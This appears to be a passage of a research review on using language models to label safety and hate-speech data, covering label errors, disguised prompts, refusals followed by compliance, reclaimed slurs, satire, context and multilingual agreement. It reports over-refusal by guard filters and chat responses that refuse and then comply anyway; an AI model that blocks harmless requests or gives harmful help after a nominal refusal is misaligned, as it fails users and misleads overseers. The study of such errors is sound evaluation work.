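To test whether the new labels were better for training, the researchers trained the same classifier twice on the same prompts, changing only the labels. In this setup, a larger model sees each prompt with its label and writes a justification for that label, and a smaller model learns to produce both the label and the justification. When a label is wrong, the smaller model therefore learns from both the wrong verdict and an argument for it.

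The classifier reached a mean F1 of 0.800 on held-out data when trained with the original labels, 0.811 with the annotators' labels, and 0.822 when the training data also included the annotators' sentences about the user's goal.

The gain from the labels alone is small enough to be chance. Another classifier in the same paper had a mean F1 of 0.818 over five benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.807 to 0.830, so an F1 of this kind is uncertain by about as much as the labels added. The estimate above also implies a small gain, since the swap would have reduced the share of wrong labels only from about 20% to 13%. The test supports the claim that the human labels were somewhat better on average, but it cannot show which individual changes were right.

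### Alarming words and cover stories

GPT-4 labels prompts less reliably when they are disguised. Rao and colleagues measured its F1 on WildGuardMix's human-labeled test set as 0.934 for direct prompts and 0.816 for adversarial ones. Both scores are probably too high, because the researchers used GPT-4's labels to decide which human labels to recheck.

F1 does not show the direction of errors, but Ferrao and colleagues broke down the errors of one of their classifiers, an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on AIMS. On the WildGuardMix test set, 69% of its 205 errors were harmful prompts marked as safe. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, 52% of its 252 errors were harmless prompts marked as harmful.

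The paper describes this as a change of direction between the two datasets, but much of the change comes from ToxicChat's prompts being mostly harmless. The classifier's F1 of 0.664 on ToxicChat implies that it caught about 250 harmful prompts and missed about 120, or a third. It flagged at most about 5% of the harmless ones. So even on ordinary user prompts, it was much more likely to miss a harmful prompt than to flag a harmless one. Its false positives outnumbered its misses only because there were so many more harmless prompts.

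The two kinds of error also arose at different steps, because the classifier had to write down the user's goal before giving a verdict. When it missed a disguised request, its description of the goal often repeated the request's framing words, such as "hypothetical", "educational" or "researcher", and left out the harmful content. When it flagged a harmless prompt, it had often described the goal correctly. For example, one user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The classifier described the question accurately but marked it as harmful. Another version, which had been rewarded in training for describing goals faithfully, wrote almost the same description and marked the prompt as safe.

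A small classifier made these errors, and a large labeling model will probably make fewer of them. If the pattern carries over to large models, a labeling prompt that asks for the user's intent first, as in the DT-Guard pipeline, may help the model recognize the intent behind a cover story. It would help less with requests that contain alarming words, because the model may already have identified the intent.

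Labels based on single words can err in both directions. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a guardrail system for businesses, audited public safety datasets and found that many labels came from keyword tagging and ignored context. A keyword list flags a tennis question that contains "smash" and passes a harmful request that contains none of the listed words. *Protect* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose new labels, which people reviewed, and allowed changes from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe.

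The choice of labeling tool can also push labels towards safe. WildGuardMix used OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated filter, to label the prompts it took from real conversations. On the WildGuardMix test set, the same filter had an F1 of only 0.121 for harmful prompts. Nearly half of the test prompts are harmful, so the filter must have missed at least 85% of the harmful ones. This is partly because its policy covers content such as hate, sexual material and violence, while WildGuardMix's also covers requests for help with fraud or misinformation. The filter labeled only 1,888 prompts in the training set.

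Instructions can also push labels in either direction. Annotators of the WildGuardMix test set were told that a query might conceal its real request and to look for it. AIMS annotators were told not to assume anything about the user's motives beyond what the text supported. On a dual-use question from someone who claims to be a student, the first instruction favors "harmful" and the second favors "safe". When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a classifier, they asked it whether a request should be answered under "reasonable AI assistant policies" but did not define these policies, so its verdicts on dual-use requests depended on whatever it had learned in training.

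Ferrao and colleagues trained three further versions of the classifier, and about 30% of the original errors remained in all of them. One was a request for "hot" truth-or-dare tasks for a party, labeled safe by a human but harmful by all four versions. Others were dual-use requests whose goals the classifier had described reasonably well but whose labels were open to dispute.

### Responses that refuse and then comply

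A chat model may apologize, decline to help and then give the instructions anyway. Rao and colleagues told their annotators to count this as compliance, along with answers that carry a warning and answers hidden in a story. They counted a response as a refusal if it fulfilled some parts of a request and declined others. This last rule makes it risky to treat refusals as safe, since the parts the model did answer may be harmful. WildGuardMix therefore has separate labels for refusal and harm.

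Harm is harder to label than refusal for both people and models. With three annotators per item, the multi-rater kappa was 0.72 for whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.50 for whether it was harmful. In the check of 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 95% of the refusal labels and 82% of the harm labels. The reported figures do not show whether GPT-4 marked too many responses as harmful or too few.

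Opening phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" don't reliably indicate what follows. A detector that searched for such phrases had an F1 of 0.663 for refusals on the test set, against 0.924 for GPT-4. A labeler that relies on the opening will mark a refusal followed by instructions as safe, a false negative. It can also mistake a helpful answer with a caveat for a refusal. Most of the types of response that an early version of the researchers' classifier mislabeled were of this sort, so they had GPT-4 write more examples for the training set.

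Large models also disagree with one another about such responses. Oesterling and colleagues found that the BeaverTails items their labeling models disagreed on most included responses that declined to answer a question but explained how to search for the answer, replies to hypothetical scenarios, and factual information about sexual behavior.

In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset from Nvidia, people gave each conversation a single label, which cannot separate a refusal from compliance. If they marked a conversation as unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response was harmful or had only declined a harmful request. A classifier trained on the data with these votes scored an F1 of at least 0.75 on harmful responses in the WildGuardMix test set, compared with about 0.51 without them.

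The model votes are clearly better than having no response labels, but they are not independent of earlier model labels. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their prompt by how well the votes correlated with labels from WildGuard, the guard model trained on WildGuardMix. If WildGuard had learned from GPT-4 to mark some kind of partial compliance as safe, this procedure would have favored models that did the same.

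### What a two-way label hides

Most safety classifiers learn from two labels, safe and harmful, even when the people who labeled the data were unsure. In AIMS, "uncertain safe" became "safe" and "uncertain harmful" became "harmful". Ferrao and colleagues defend this by noting that annotators who disagreed usually chose neighboring labels on the four-point scale. But the two uncertain labels are themselves neighbors, and the merger turns them into opposite labels. Two annotators who were both nearly undecided can therefore appear to disagree completely, and a classifier trained on one of their labels gets no information that the case was close.

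Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to use the label "Needs Caution" when the context was insufficient or they could not tell whether a text was toxic. At least three people labeled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. Of the 29,048 items with human labels, 15,012 had the majority label "unsafe", 10,196 "safe" and 3,840 "Needs Caution".

For training, the researchers converted all 3,840 items to "safe" to obtain a permissive model. They left a defensive model, which would treat these items as unsafe, to future work. Because of the conversion to "safe", more than a quarter of the human-labeled items that count as safe in training are ones the annotators did not label safe. Converting the 3,840 items to "unsafe" instead would raise the share of unsafe items from 52% to 65%.

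An earlier version of the dataset, from 2024, came with both kinds of model, and Rao and colleagues tested them as filters for a chat model. They sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in deceptive frames, and used GPT-4 to judge whether it had complied:

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Permissive ("Needs Caution" means safe) | 32.7% | 3.6% |
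| Defensive ("Needs Caution" means harmful) | 12.4% | 16.0% |

The defensive filter let through fewer than half as many harmful prompts as the permissive one but blocked more than four times as many harmless ones. It had the higher F1 on the adversarial prompts in the WildGuardMix test set (0.745 against 0.629), while the permissive filter had the higher F1 on ToxicChat (0.730 against 0.700).

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the choice to convert "Needs Caution" labels to safe or unsafe should depend on the product, since users of a gaming chatbot may accept dark humor that would be out of place in a business tool. Builders can make that choice only if the dataset still records which items were uncertain. The label also covers both texts with too little context and texts the annotator could not decide on, which a builder may want to treat differently. A few training sets keep a third label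 through to the final classifier, as Liu and colleagues did with 44,763 "borderline" items.

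## How do models label satire, quotation and reclaimed slurs?

Ghosh and colleagues' annotators used "Needs Caution" partly for texts with too little context to judge. Social media posts often lack context, and the same words can be abuse or a protest against abuse, depending on who wrote them, for whom and why. Here are three invented examples:

- Satire: during a row about immigration, someone posts, "The council must ban foreigners from the park. I saw their children enjoying the swings." The writer is mocking people who want such bans.
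- Quotation: "The man upstairs told me that people like me belong in a gas chamber. I've called the police." The writer is reporting a threat.
- Reclaimed slur: a lesbian writes to her friends, "Calling all dykes, pool night at mine on Friday." A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it among themselves as a friendly or proud name.

Similar words would be harmful in other circumstances. The post about the park could be serious on an anti-immigrant forum, and a stranger who writes "dykes" under a photo of two women is insulting them. A labeling model usually gets only the policy and the text, without information about the author, the audience or the earlier conversation. If it judges by the words alone, it will mark all three examples as harmful, but if it is too ready to see a joke or friendly banter, it will label real abuse as harmless.

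### Reclaimed slurs

GPT-4 already had trouble with slurs in 2023. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested how well it rated the toxicity of comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The researchers examined 200 of its errors by hand, half of them false positives. In 34 of the 100 false positives, GPT-4 had flagged the comment because of profanity, slurs or stereotypes, even when the comment was neutral or friendly. One such comment used a form of the n-word in passing about someone in jean shorts. In another 28, the researchers agreed with GPT-4 rather than the human label.

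A more recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), looks only at reclaimed slurs. It used 300 English posts, 100 each with the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post. They were told to assume that the author belonged to that community and to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

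The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o and small models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat families) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). It also included Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer from Google. The general-purpose models had to answer "reclaimed" or "derogatory". Most of the moderation systems can only flag or score a text, so the researchers counted a flag or a high score as "derogatory".

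Across all 300 posts, the systems' kappa with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, and was right on 37%. The test is a little unfair in WildGuard's case, because it was trained to judge requests to a chatbot and here it judged posts as if they were requests.

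All the systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where the highest kappa was 0.04 and most were below zero. With 100 posts per slur, each kappa is uncertain by roughly ±0.2, so the negative values are best read as chance-level agreement. Chance and Chang cannot establish the cause, but they note that reclaimed use of the b-word is common well beyond the group it targets. Dialect may also play a part. The errors included false negatives, as Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory b-word posts a hate score close to zero.

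The "purpose" in the paper's title means what a system was built for, which made little difference. ShieldGemma did better than the general-purpose Gemma 2, LlamaGuard 3 about as well as Llama 3, and WildGuard worse than its general-purpose counterpart. The speaker's intent also made little difference, because the systems often judged posts by the slur itself. LlamaGuard 3's policy forbids text that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a slur within the group does neither, so the policy as worded allows it. LlamaGuard 3 still flagged many reclaimed posts, mostly as hate, the same category it gave the derogatory ones.

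Chance and Chang tested the effect of wording by giving two prompts to the models that accept instructions. The first asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The second also defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. Agreement with the community improved for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse, because most of the labels they changed had been right. The second prompt added the definitions and the assumption at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Agreement under the first prompt may have been poor partly because the models were not told to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the human annotators were.

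The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, where their wording, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", appeared throughout. The word "reclamatory", which only the second prompt contained, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. A labeling model can therefore repeat the policy's language in its reasoning without applying the policy correctly.

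ShieldGemma outputs a probability that a text violates its policy, which explicitly names racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the model's F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The larger drop for reclaimed posts means the sentence helped the model tell the two uses apart a little, although Chance and Chang describe the change as a uniform shift that did not help. The added sentence also risks letting more derogatory posts through.

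The language models in the audit are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models may do better, but the audit did not test any.

### Quotation

A post can contain hateful words because its author is reporting or condemning them. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 moderated comments under the rules of Reddit communities. On r/worldnews, it flagged a reply as hate speech even though the reply defended Jewish people against a stereotype by ridiculing another user's "Jew Boogeyman".

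Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, found the same confusion in ordinary posts. Three native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. For each language or country, the researchers took the existing classifier that best detected hate, nearly always Perspective API, and inspected the non-hateful tweets among the 0.5% it scored highest for hate. Offensive tweets that did not target a protected group made up 38% of that top 0.5% on average. The other false positives were mainly tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, and tweets whose meaning depended on context or spelling. The paper does not give a separate figure for quotation.

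Perspective API is an older kind of system than the large models that label training data, so this error analysis shows only that quotation confuses classifiers. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which caught most of the hateful tweets but with very low precision. They did not sort its errors by type, so the results don't show how many were quotations.

Two features of the test would have lowered GPT-5.1's precision in any case. First, only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and precision falls as harmful texts become rarer. Second, the prompt listed threats, slurs and dehumanizing language as typical of hate speech and included an instruction to ignore posts that were merely offensive, political or profane, but it did not mention quotation, satire or reclaimed slurs. Under these instructions, a model could easily mark the invented post about the man upstairs as hateful, since it contains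 a threat against a group. The human annotators did not find the task easy either, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.50.

### Jokes and hostile humor

Models also make the opposite mistake and miss hostility because it looks like a joke. Kumar and colleagues found that, of the 100 toxic comments GPT-4 missed in 2023, it had taken 23 for sarcasm or humor and another 22 for opinions. The prompt defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and a joke can easily meet that definition. So GPT-4 may have recognized the humor correctly and still applied the definition wrongly.

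Newer models made both errors on YouTube comments. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) had two reviewers label 5,080 comments under four videos that attracted a lot of abuse, then ran three models on the same comments. The reviewers agreed on 91% of the comments and settled the rest by discussion. Given the share of comments that were harmful, 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77, slightly below the 0.83 the paper reports.

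| Model | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 143 of 3,746 (3.8%) | 212 of 1,334 (15.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 354 (9.5%) | 167 (12.5%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83 (2.2%) | 373 (28.0%) |

All three models missed harmful comments at a higher rate than they flagged harmless ones. The false positives included jokes, phrases from memes and rhetorical questions. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the reviewers read as ordinary exaggeration about a performer. Claude and Gemini flagged a remark that someone "ain't even real", a common phrase in memes. Another false positive was the skeptical question "You just gonna act like nothing happened?" The models rarely made the same mistakes, and only 12 harmless comments were flagged by all three.

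The missed comments often disguised hostility as humor, praise or concern. GPT-4.1 did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude did not flag a suggestion to send a creator "back to Arkham", the asylum in the Batman comics. Claude also flagged harmless sarcasm and friendly roasts. Making such a model stricter would catch more disguised insults but also flag more harmless jokes.

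Muminovic gives examples of these errors but does not count how many involved humor. The very short prompt asked whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" without defining these terms, so some disagreements may come from different ideas of what counts as bullying. Smaller classifiers also have trouble with sarcasm, and in the German TikTok project all of them misread the same sarcastic comment.

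### Satire

Few studies, if any, have compared a recent model's harmful-or-safe labels on satire with human ones. Two papers from 2025 come close.

In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B judged the toxicity of satirical headlines written by three older models and of the serious headlines they were based on. It marked 78% to 89% of the satirical headlines as toxic, depending on which model wrote them, and about 82% of the serious ones. The percentages suggest samples of only 82 to 99 headlines per model, so the differences between satirical and serious headlines amount to about four to six headlines per model and could easily be chance. The high rate for serious headlines could mean that the labeler is too strict or that the headlines had unpleasant subjects, but there are no human labels for harm to check this against.

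Kasu, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, had GPT-4o write 9,000 jokes in English and four Indian languages, based on false claims from fact-checking sites. Each joke had a machine label for how satirical it was, from 1 to 3, and five trained annotators graded 900 of them on the same scale. The kappa between the machine and human grades was 0.36 overall and 0.45 for English, so they often disagreed about how satirical a joke was. However, a labeling model does not need a precise satire grade to decide whether a text is harmful. A joke that spreads a false claim could break a misinformation policy however obvious the satire is. The dataset has no harmful-or-safe labels.

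Results on slurs and sarcastic insults cannot show how well models label satire. Satire often contains no slur, and the writer may state a view only to ridicule it, so a labeler has to know what the text is making fun of. How often current labeling models get this wrong is unknown.

### Missing context

Muminovic told the models to make sure they understood "the context, tone and potential impact" of each comment, but showed them only the comment itself. Some abuse can't be recognized that way. For example, a comment urging people to unfollow a creator can look harmless alone but be one of dozens in a coordinated campaign.

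To test how much context helps, Kumar and colleagues took 4,131 Reddit replies that GPT-3.5 had judged differently from the human moderators and asked it to judge them again, this time with the comment each reply was answering. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. Roughly 85% of the errors were false positives, based on these percentages.

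The difference is plausible, because the earlier comment can show that an angry reply is defending someone. But many missed insults are recognizable without context. When the researchers examined GPT-3.5's errors on r/worldnews, about half of the false negatives were attacks it had failed to recognize, some as plain as calling another user a moron.

The 35% probably overstates the benefit of the extra comment. The researchers reran only the replies that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so they could not measure how many correct labels the comment would have turned into errors. Any change to the prompt would also have flipped some of the wrong verdicts by chance. The moderators' decisions were not always a good reference either. On r/worldnews, the researchers agreed with GPT-3.5 rather than the moderators on 48% of its supposed false positives.

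An earlier comment rarely reveals whether the person who wrote a slur belongs to the group it targets. A builder can tell the model to assume they do, as Chance and Chang did in their second prompt, but on a real platform the model would then also excuse slurs from outsiders. Many posts in their audit weren't written by someone speaking to their own community, since 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to trick hate speech classifiers. The human labels record how each slur would read if a group member had written it, so they don't show whether the post was harmful coming from its actual author.

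## Are model labels less reliable in other languages and cultures?

Chance and Chang tested reclaimed slurs in English, the language with the most training text for labeling models. In other languages, a labeling model can also misread the words. In Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, "ceca" is a slur for people from India. It comes from the initials of a trade agreement between India and Singapore, and a model that has learned only that meaning will miss the insult.

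A model can also understand the words but judge them by another society's standards for what is offensive. For example, human annotators applied the label "violence" to a Bangla comment demanding that a man called Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of Bangladesh's cricket board. The words are easy to translate, but a reader needs to know how people in Bangladesh talk about cricket officials to tell a threat from a fan's ordinary anger.

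A glossary, or a model with more training in the language, can reduce misreadings, but if the standards differ, someone has to decide whose standards the policy follows. To tell the two problems apart, researchers can give the model the same text again with an accurate translation and notes on the slang. Errors that disappear came from misreading the language, and the rest probably came from a difference in standards. Researchers rarely run this test, so the cause of low agreement in a language is usually unknown.

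### Bangla hate speech

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students sorted each comment into one of six categories (offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful), and their majority vote became the reference label. The models chose from the same six categories, with instructions in Bangla.

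To look for bias, the researchers told each model it was an annotator with a certain identity, such as female, Muslim, journalist or politician. They then changed the identity to its opposite, such as "Not Female", and counted how many labels changed. This measures the effect of the identity in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the models label comments about one group differently from comments about another.

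The table gives results for eight of the models. The first column of figures is the average kappa with the human labels over eleven identities. The second is the share of labels that changed between an identity and its opposite, given as a range from the least to the most sensitive pair. The third is the range of kappas for the identity "Female" under four versions of the prompt. The researchers tried these versions only on the comments about gender.

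| Model | Average kappa | Labels changed by identity | Kappa under four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.05 | 0.6–8.9% | 0.25–0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.21 | 11.2–31.5% | 0.18–0.25 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.63 | 4.5–10.4% | 0.43–0.75 |
| o1 | 0.66 | 4.5–7.0% | 0.82–0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.68 | 0.9–7.9% | 0.20–0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 4.9–12.2% | 0.29–0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.73 | 2.1–5.4% | 0.23–0.37 |
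| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.76 | 2.2–9.0% | 0.73–0.80 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most sensitive to identity, changing almost a third of its labels when the prompt said "Not Journalist" instead of "Journalist". For nine of the 17 models, the politician pair changed the most labels. A model can change few labels and still label poorly. Llama 3.2 changed only 0.6% of its labels between "Female" and "Not Female", yet its agreement with the human labels was barely above chance. The test counts every change as bias, although people of different backgrounds label differently. There is also no figure for how many labels change when the same prompt runs twice.

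Rewording the prompt had larger effects. The four versions were a single line, a few sentences that stated the goal, a bulleted list, and instructions with worked examples. Qwen 2.5's kappa rose from 0.20 with the single line to 0.82 with the few sentences, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.78 with the single line to 0.29 with the examples. With the identity "Female", twelve of the 17 models agreed less with people when given examples than when given only the single line. The instructions were in Bangla, so a longer prompt may have given the models more to misread, but the examples could also have misled them. Among the models that agreed well with people, only o1 and Llama 3.3 had nearly the same agreement across all four prompts.

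Hasan and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better labelers, but their evidence is mixed. Among the Llama models, the average kappa was 0.05 at 3 billion parameters, 0.73 at 8 billion, 0.63 at 11 billion and 0.76 at 70 billion. DeepSeek R1's larger version scored 0.74 and its smaller one 0.44, while Mistral's two models both scored near 0.14. Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence because OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, so the paper uses estimates. The paper gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of a larger model that did worse than a smaller one, Qwen 2.5, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was also much older.

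Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.73 in the main test but never exceeded 0.39 under the four prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. For GPT-4o Mini in the role of a politician, kappa is 0.42 in the text but 0.60 in the table. The ranking of individual models is therefore uncertain, but the sensitivity to wording is too large and widespread to come from a few wrong entries.

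In a smaller test, which is the most relevant to a safety classifier, the researchers reduced the six labels step by step to two. With two labels, the smallest model of each family reached a kappa between 0.80 and 0.97. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from about 0.2 with six labels to above 0.9 with two. This suggests that the models had often recognized hateful comments but disagreed with the students about the type of hate. However, the researchers do not report what they did with comments whose label they had removed. If they dropped those comments, the two-label test was also easier, and the high scores are weaker evidence about the original 5,000 comments.

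The models' explanations did not help identify wrong labels. Even Llama 3.2's explanations scored around 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to the human ones, but the researchers acknowledge that the similarity measure gives high scores to almost any explanation on the same subject. They also do not report how often the three students agreed, so we cannot tell how far the best model's 0.76 is from what human labelers could achieve.

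### Twelve languages of South Asia

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels in 12 languages. They wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, which native speakers translated. Ten chat models answered every prompt in every language, and GPT-4o labeled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labeled 3,000 of the answers.

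GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators averaged 0.64 over the harm categories. By language it was:

- 0.69 for Hindi and 0.67 for Bengali
- 0.65 for Marathi and Urdu, and 0.64 for Tamil
- 0.63 for Gujarati, Kannada and Telugu
- 0.61 for Odia and Malayalam, 0.60 for Punjabi and 0.57 for Nepali

When two annotators labeled the same answers, their kappa with each other was 0.67, so GPT-4o's kappa of 0.64 with the annotators was close to the human level. If the annotators used the four labels in about the same proportions as GPT-4o, a kappa of 0.64 means that GPT-4o and the annotators gave the same label to about 76% of the answers. Some of the mismatches would not matter to a safety classifier. The instructions counted an appropriate refusal as safe but also had a separate label for refusals, so two labelers could choose different labels for the same harmless answer.

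The order of the languages roughly follows the amount of text available for training, as we would expect if GPT-4o understood Nepali less well than Hindi. But with about 250 answers per language, each kappa is uncertain by about ±0.08, so only the gap between the two ends of the list stands out. There were 18 annotators for 12 languages, so most languages had only one or two. A strict Nepali annotator would therefore lower the score just as a model with poor Nepali would. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked that two other models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces a model can process, recognized all the scripts. This is little evidence about GPT-4o, and a model can process a script without understanding the sentence.

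The results by subject are some evidence that standards differ. GPT-4o agreed best with the annotators on harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70), which mean much the same in any country. Agreement was lower on gender and caste discrimination (0.61) and political manipulation (0.61), which require knowledge of local groups and disputes. But it was 0.67 on religious hatred, which also depends on local knowledge, and 0.59 on misinformation and conspiracy theories, which also divided English-speaking labelers of election posts.

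In a separate check of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe answers that GPT-4o had marked as safe and 15 harmless ones that it had marked as unsafe. The missed answers included caste stereotypes and false medical advice. Over the whole collection, GPT-4o marked 18.7% of answers as unsafe. If it marked the same share in the check, it missed about a third of the unsafe answers and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Some of the misses may have occurred because the annotators were instructed to choose "unsafe" for an answer that felt 60/40 unsafe, while GPT-4o's prompt had no such rule.

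In the paper, a chat model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. The chat models wrote a different answer in each language, so this figure doesn't measure how consistent GPT-4o's labels are. Requiring all 12 labels to match is also a very demanding standard. If each language independently had an 84% chance of the usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time.

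Part of the variation may come from the 200-token limit on answers. Models tend to need more tokens (the pieces into which they split text) for scripts such as Odia, so more of the Odia answers may have stopped mid-sentence. GPT-4o labeled one Kannada answer "ambiguous" because it was unfinished, and Odia had some of the highest rates of that label.

### Thirteen languages with written rules

In IndicSafe, GPT-4o had to decide what counts as offensive or manipulative from a one-line definition. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gave its labeling models a specific rule for each text. GPT-5 extracted the rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI, each in its original language, and none of the benchmark's texts are translations. The 13 language settings include French in France and French in Canada, which have different source documents.

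Language models then generated requests and responses that broke or followed each rule. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each text, and the researchers kept only the texts on which at least four models agreed. To check the labels, they drew 20 texts of each of four types in every language and had ten people judge each text. These people came from the crowdwork site Prolific, spoke the text's language as their first or main one, and saw the same rule as the models.

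The individual human verdicts matched the models' label 81.6% of the time. The average was 88.1% for simple requests and 82.8% for requests that hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. It was also 82.8% for requests with added text meant to fool a guard model, but only 72.6% for responses, which the researchers had deliberately written near the boundary of the rule. By language, the match rates were:

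| Language | Simple requests | Responses | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91.5% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| English | 91.0% | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Dutch | 88.5% | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Arabic | 90.5% | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 69.5% | 81.9% |
| Portuguese | 87.0% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| French (France) | 89.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| French (Canada) | 88.0% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| German | 86.0% | 73.5% | 80.6% |
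| Japanese | 88.0% | 70.0% | 80.6% |
| Turkish | 85.5% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Korean | 86.5% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Spanish | 85.0% | 73.0% | 80.1% |

The type of text mattered far more than the language. Scores for simple requests and for responses differed by about 15 points, while the best and worst languages differed by four, which could be chance with only 80 texts per language. English did not score highest, and Spanish did no better than Turkish, even though Spanish has far more training text.

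The differences are small partly because the written rule left less room for cultural standards. A person in Seoul and a model trained mostly on English can agree that a request to hide a required notice breaks a rule about notices, even if they would label offensive content differently. Many of the rules are of this kind and concern how companies build and run AI systems. Five of the European settings draw at least partly on the same law, the EU AI Act. All 13 settings also use languages with a large amount of online text, so the results do not carry over to Odia or Nepali.

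Requiring four of five models to agree also raised the match rates, because it removed many of the texts on which the models disagreed. The rates cover only the remaining labels, so a single model labeling every text would probably do worse.

The response labels deserve more doubt than the average suggests. If half of the responses broke their rule, the individual raters' match rate of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45. The majority of the ten raters matched the models' label on 82.7% of the 260 responses, but would have matched on about 89% if every rater had been equally likely to disagree with the label on every response. The disagreement was therefore concentrated on certain responses, and on some of those most raters rejected the label that at least four models had given. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether those raters thought the models too strict or too lenient.

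### Singapore

Two projects at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used model labels for Singlish, which mixes English with words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) used GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, all now long out of date, to label 138,000 comments from local forums.

Their labeling prompt identified the text as Singlish, explained common local slurs, and included an instruction to consider Singapore's social context. It also included labeled examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The full prompt did better than versions that left out one of these parts. The slang and the social context were in the same part, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

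A fourth model, Llama 2, marked nearly every text as unsafe. On a test set of 200 difficult texts, 143 of them unsafe, it caught every unsafe text but had a precision of only 0.73. The researchers dropped the model after several prompt changes failed to fix this.

Foo and Khoo then had 95 workers who understood Singlish label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers per text. All three gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 52.9% of the texts. Three people who each flagged a random fifth of the texts would agree about as often (0.2³ + 0.8³ = 0.52). How far the agreement exceeds chance depends on how many texts the workers flagged. Agreement on single categories was higher, from 67.3% for toxic and 70.6% for hateful content to 95.5% for self-harm. The overall verdict had the lowest rate because a disagreement about any of the seven categories can split it.

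All three workers agreed and all three models agreed on only 3,332 texts, or 28% of those the workers labeled. The models matched the workers on 94.1% of these texts and gave the opposite label on the rest, almost 200. The 94.1% figure leaves out the other 72% of texts, which include every text on which the workers were divided.

The counts are also smaller than the paper's percentages imply. People agreed with each other on 94.6% of the labels for sexual content, and the models did on more than 96%, so both groups should have been unanimous on at least 10,800 texts. The published match rate covers only 4,234 texts, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

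The paper concludes that a model with a good labeling prompt can label more accurately and consistently than crowd workers. The results support the claim about consistency, but not the claim about accuracy on the contested texts, because those texts have no agreed label to check the models against.

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used newer models and chose them more carefully. They built RabakBench, a safety benchmark of 1,341 Singlish texts drawn from forums and from attempts to fool guard models. To find good labelers, they compared six models with six trained annotators who spoke fluent Singlish, on 50 texts. They used a procedure called the alt-test, which asks whether a model could replace one member of a human panel:

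1. Set one of the six people aside.
2. For each text, measure how closely that person's labels match those of the other five, and how closely the model's labels match them.
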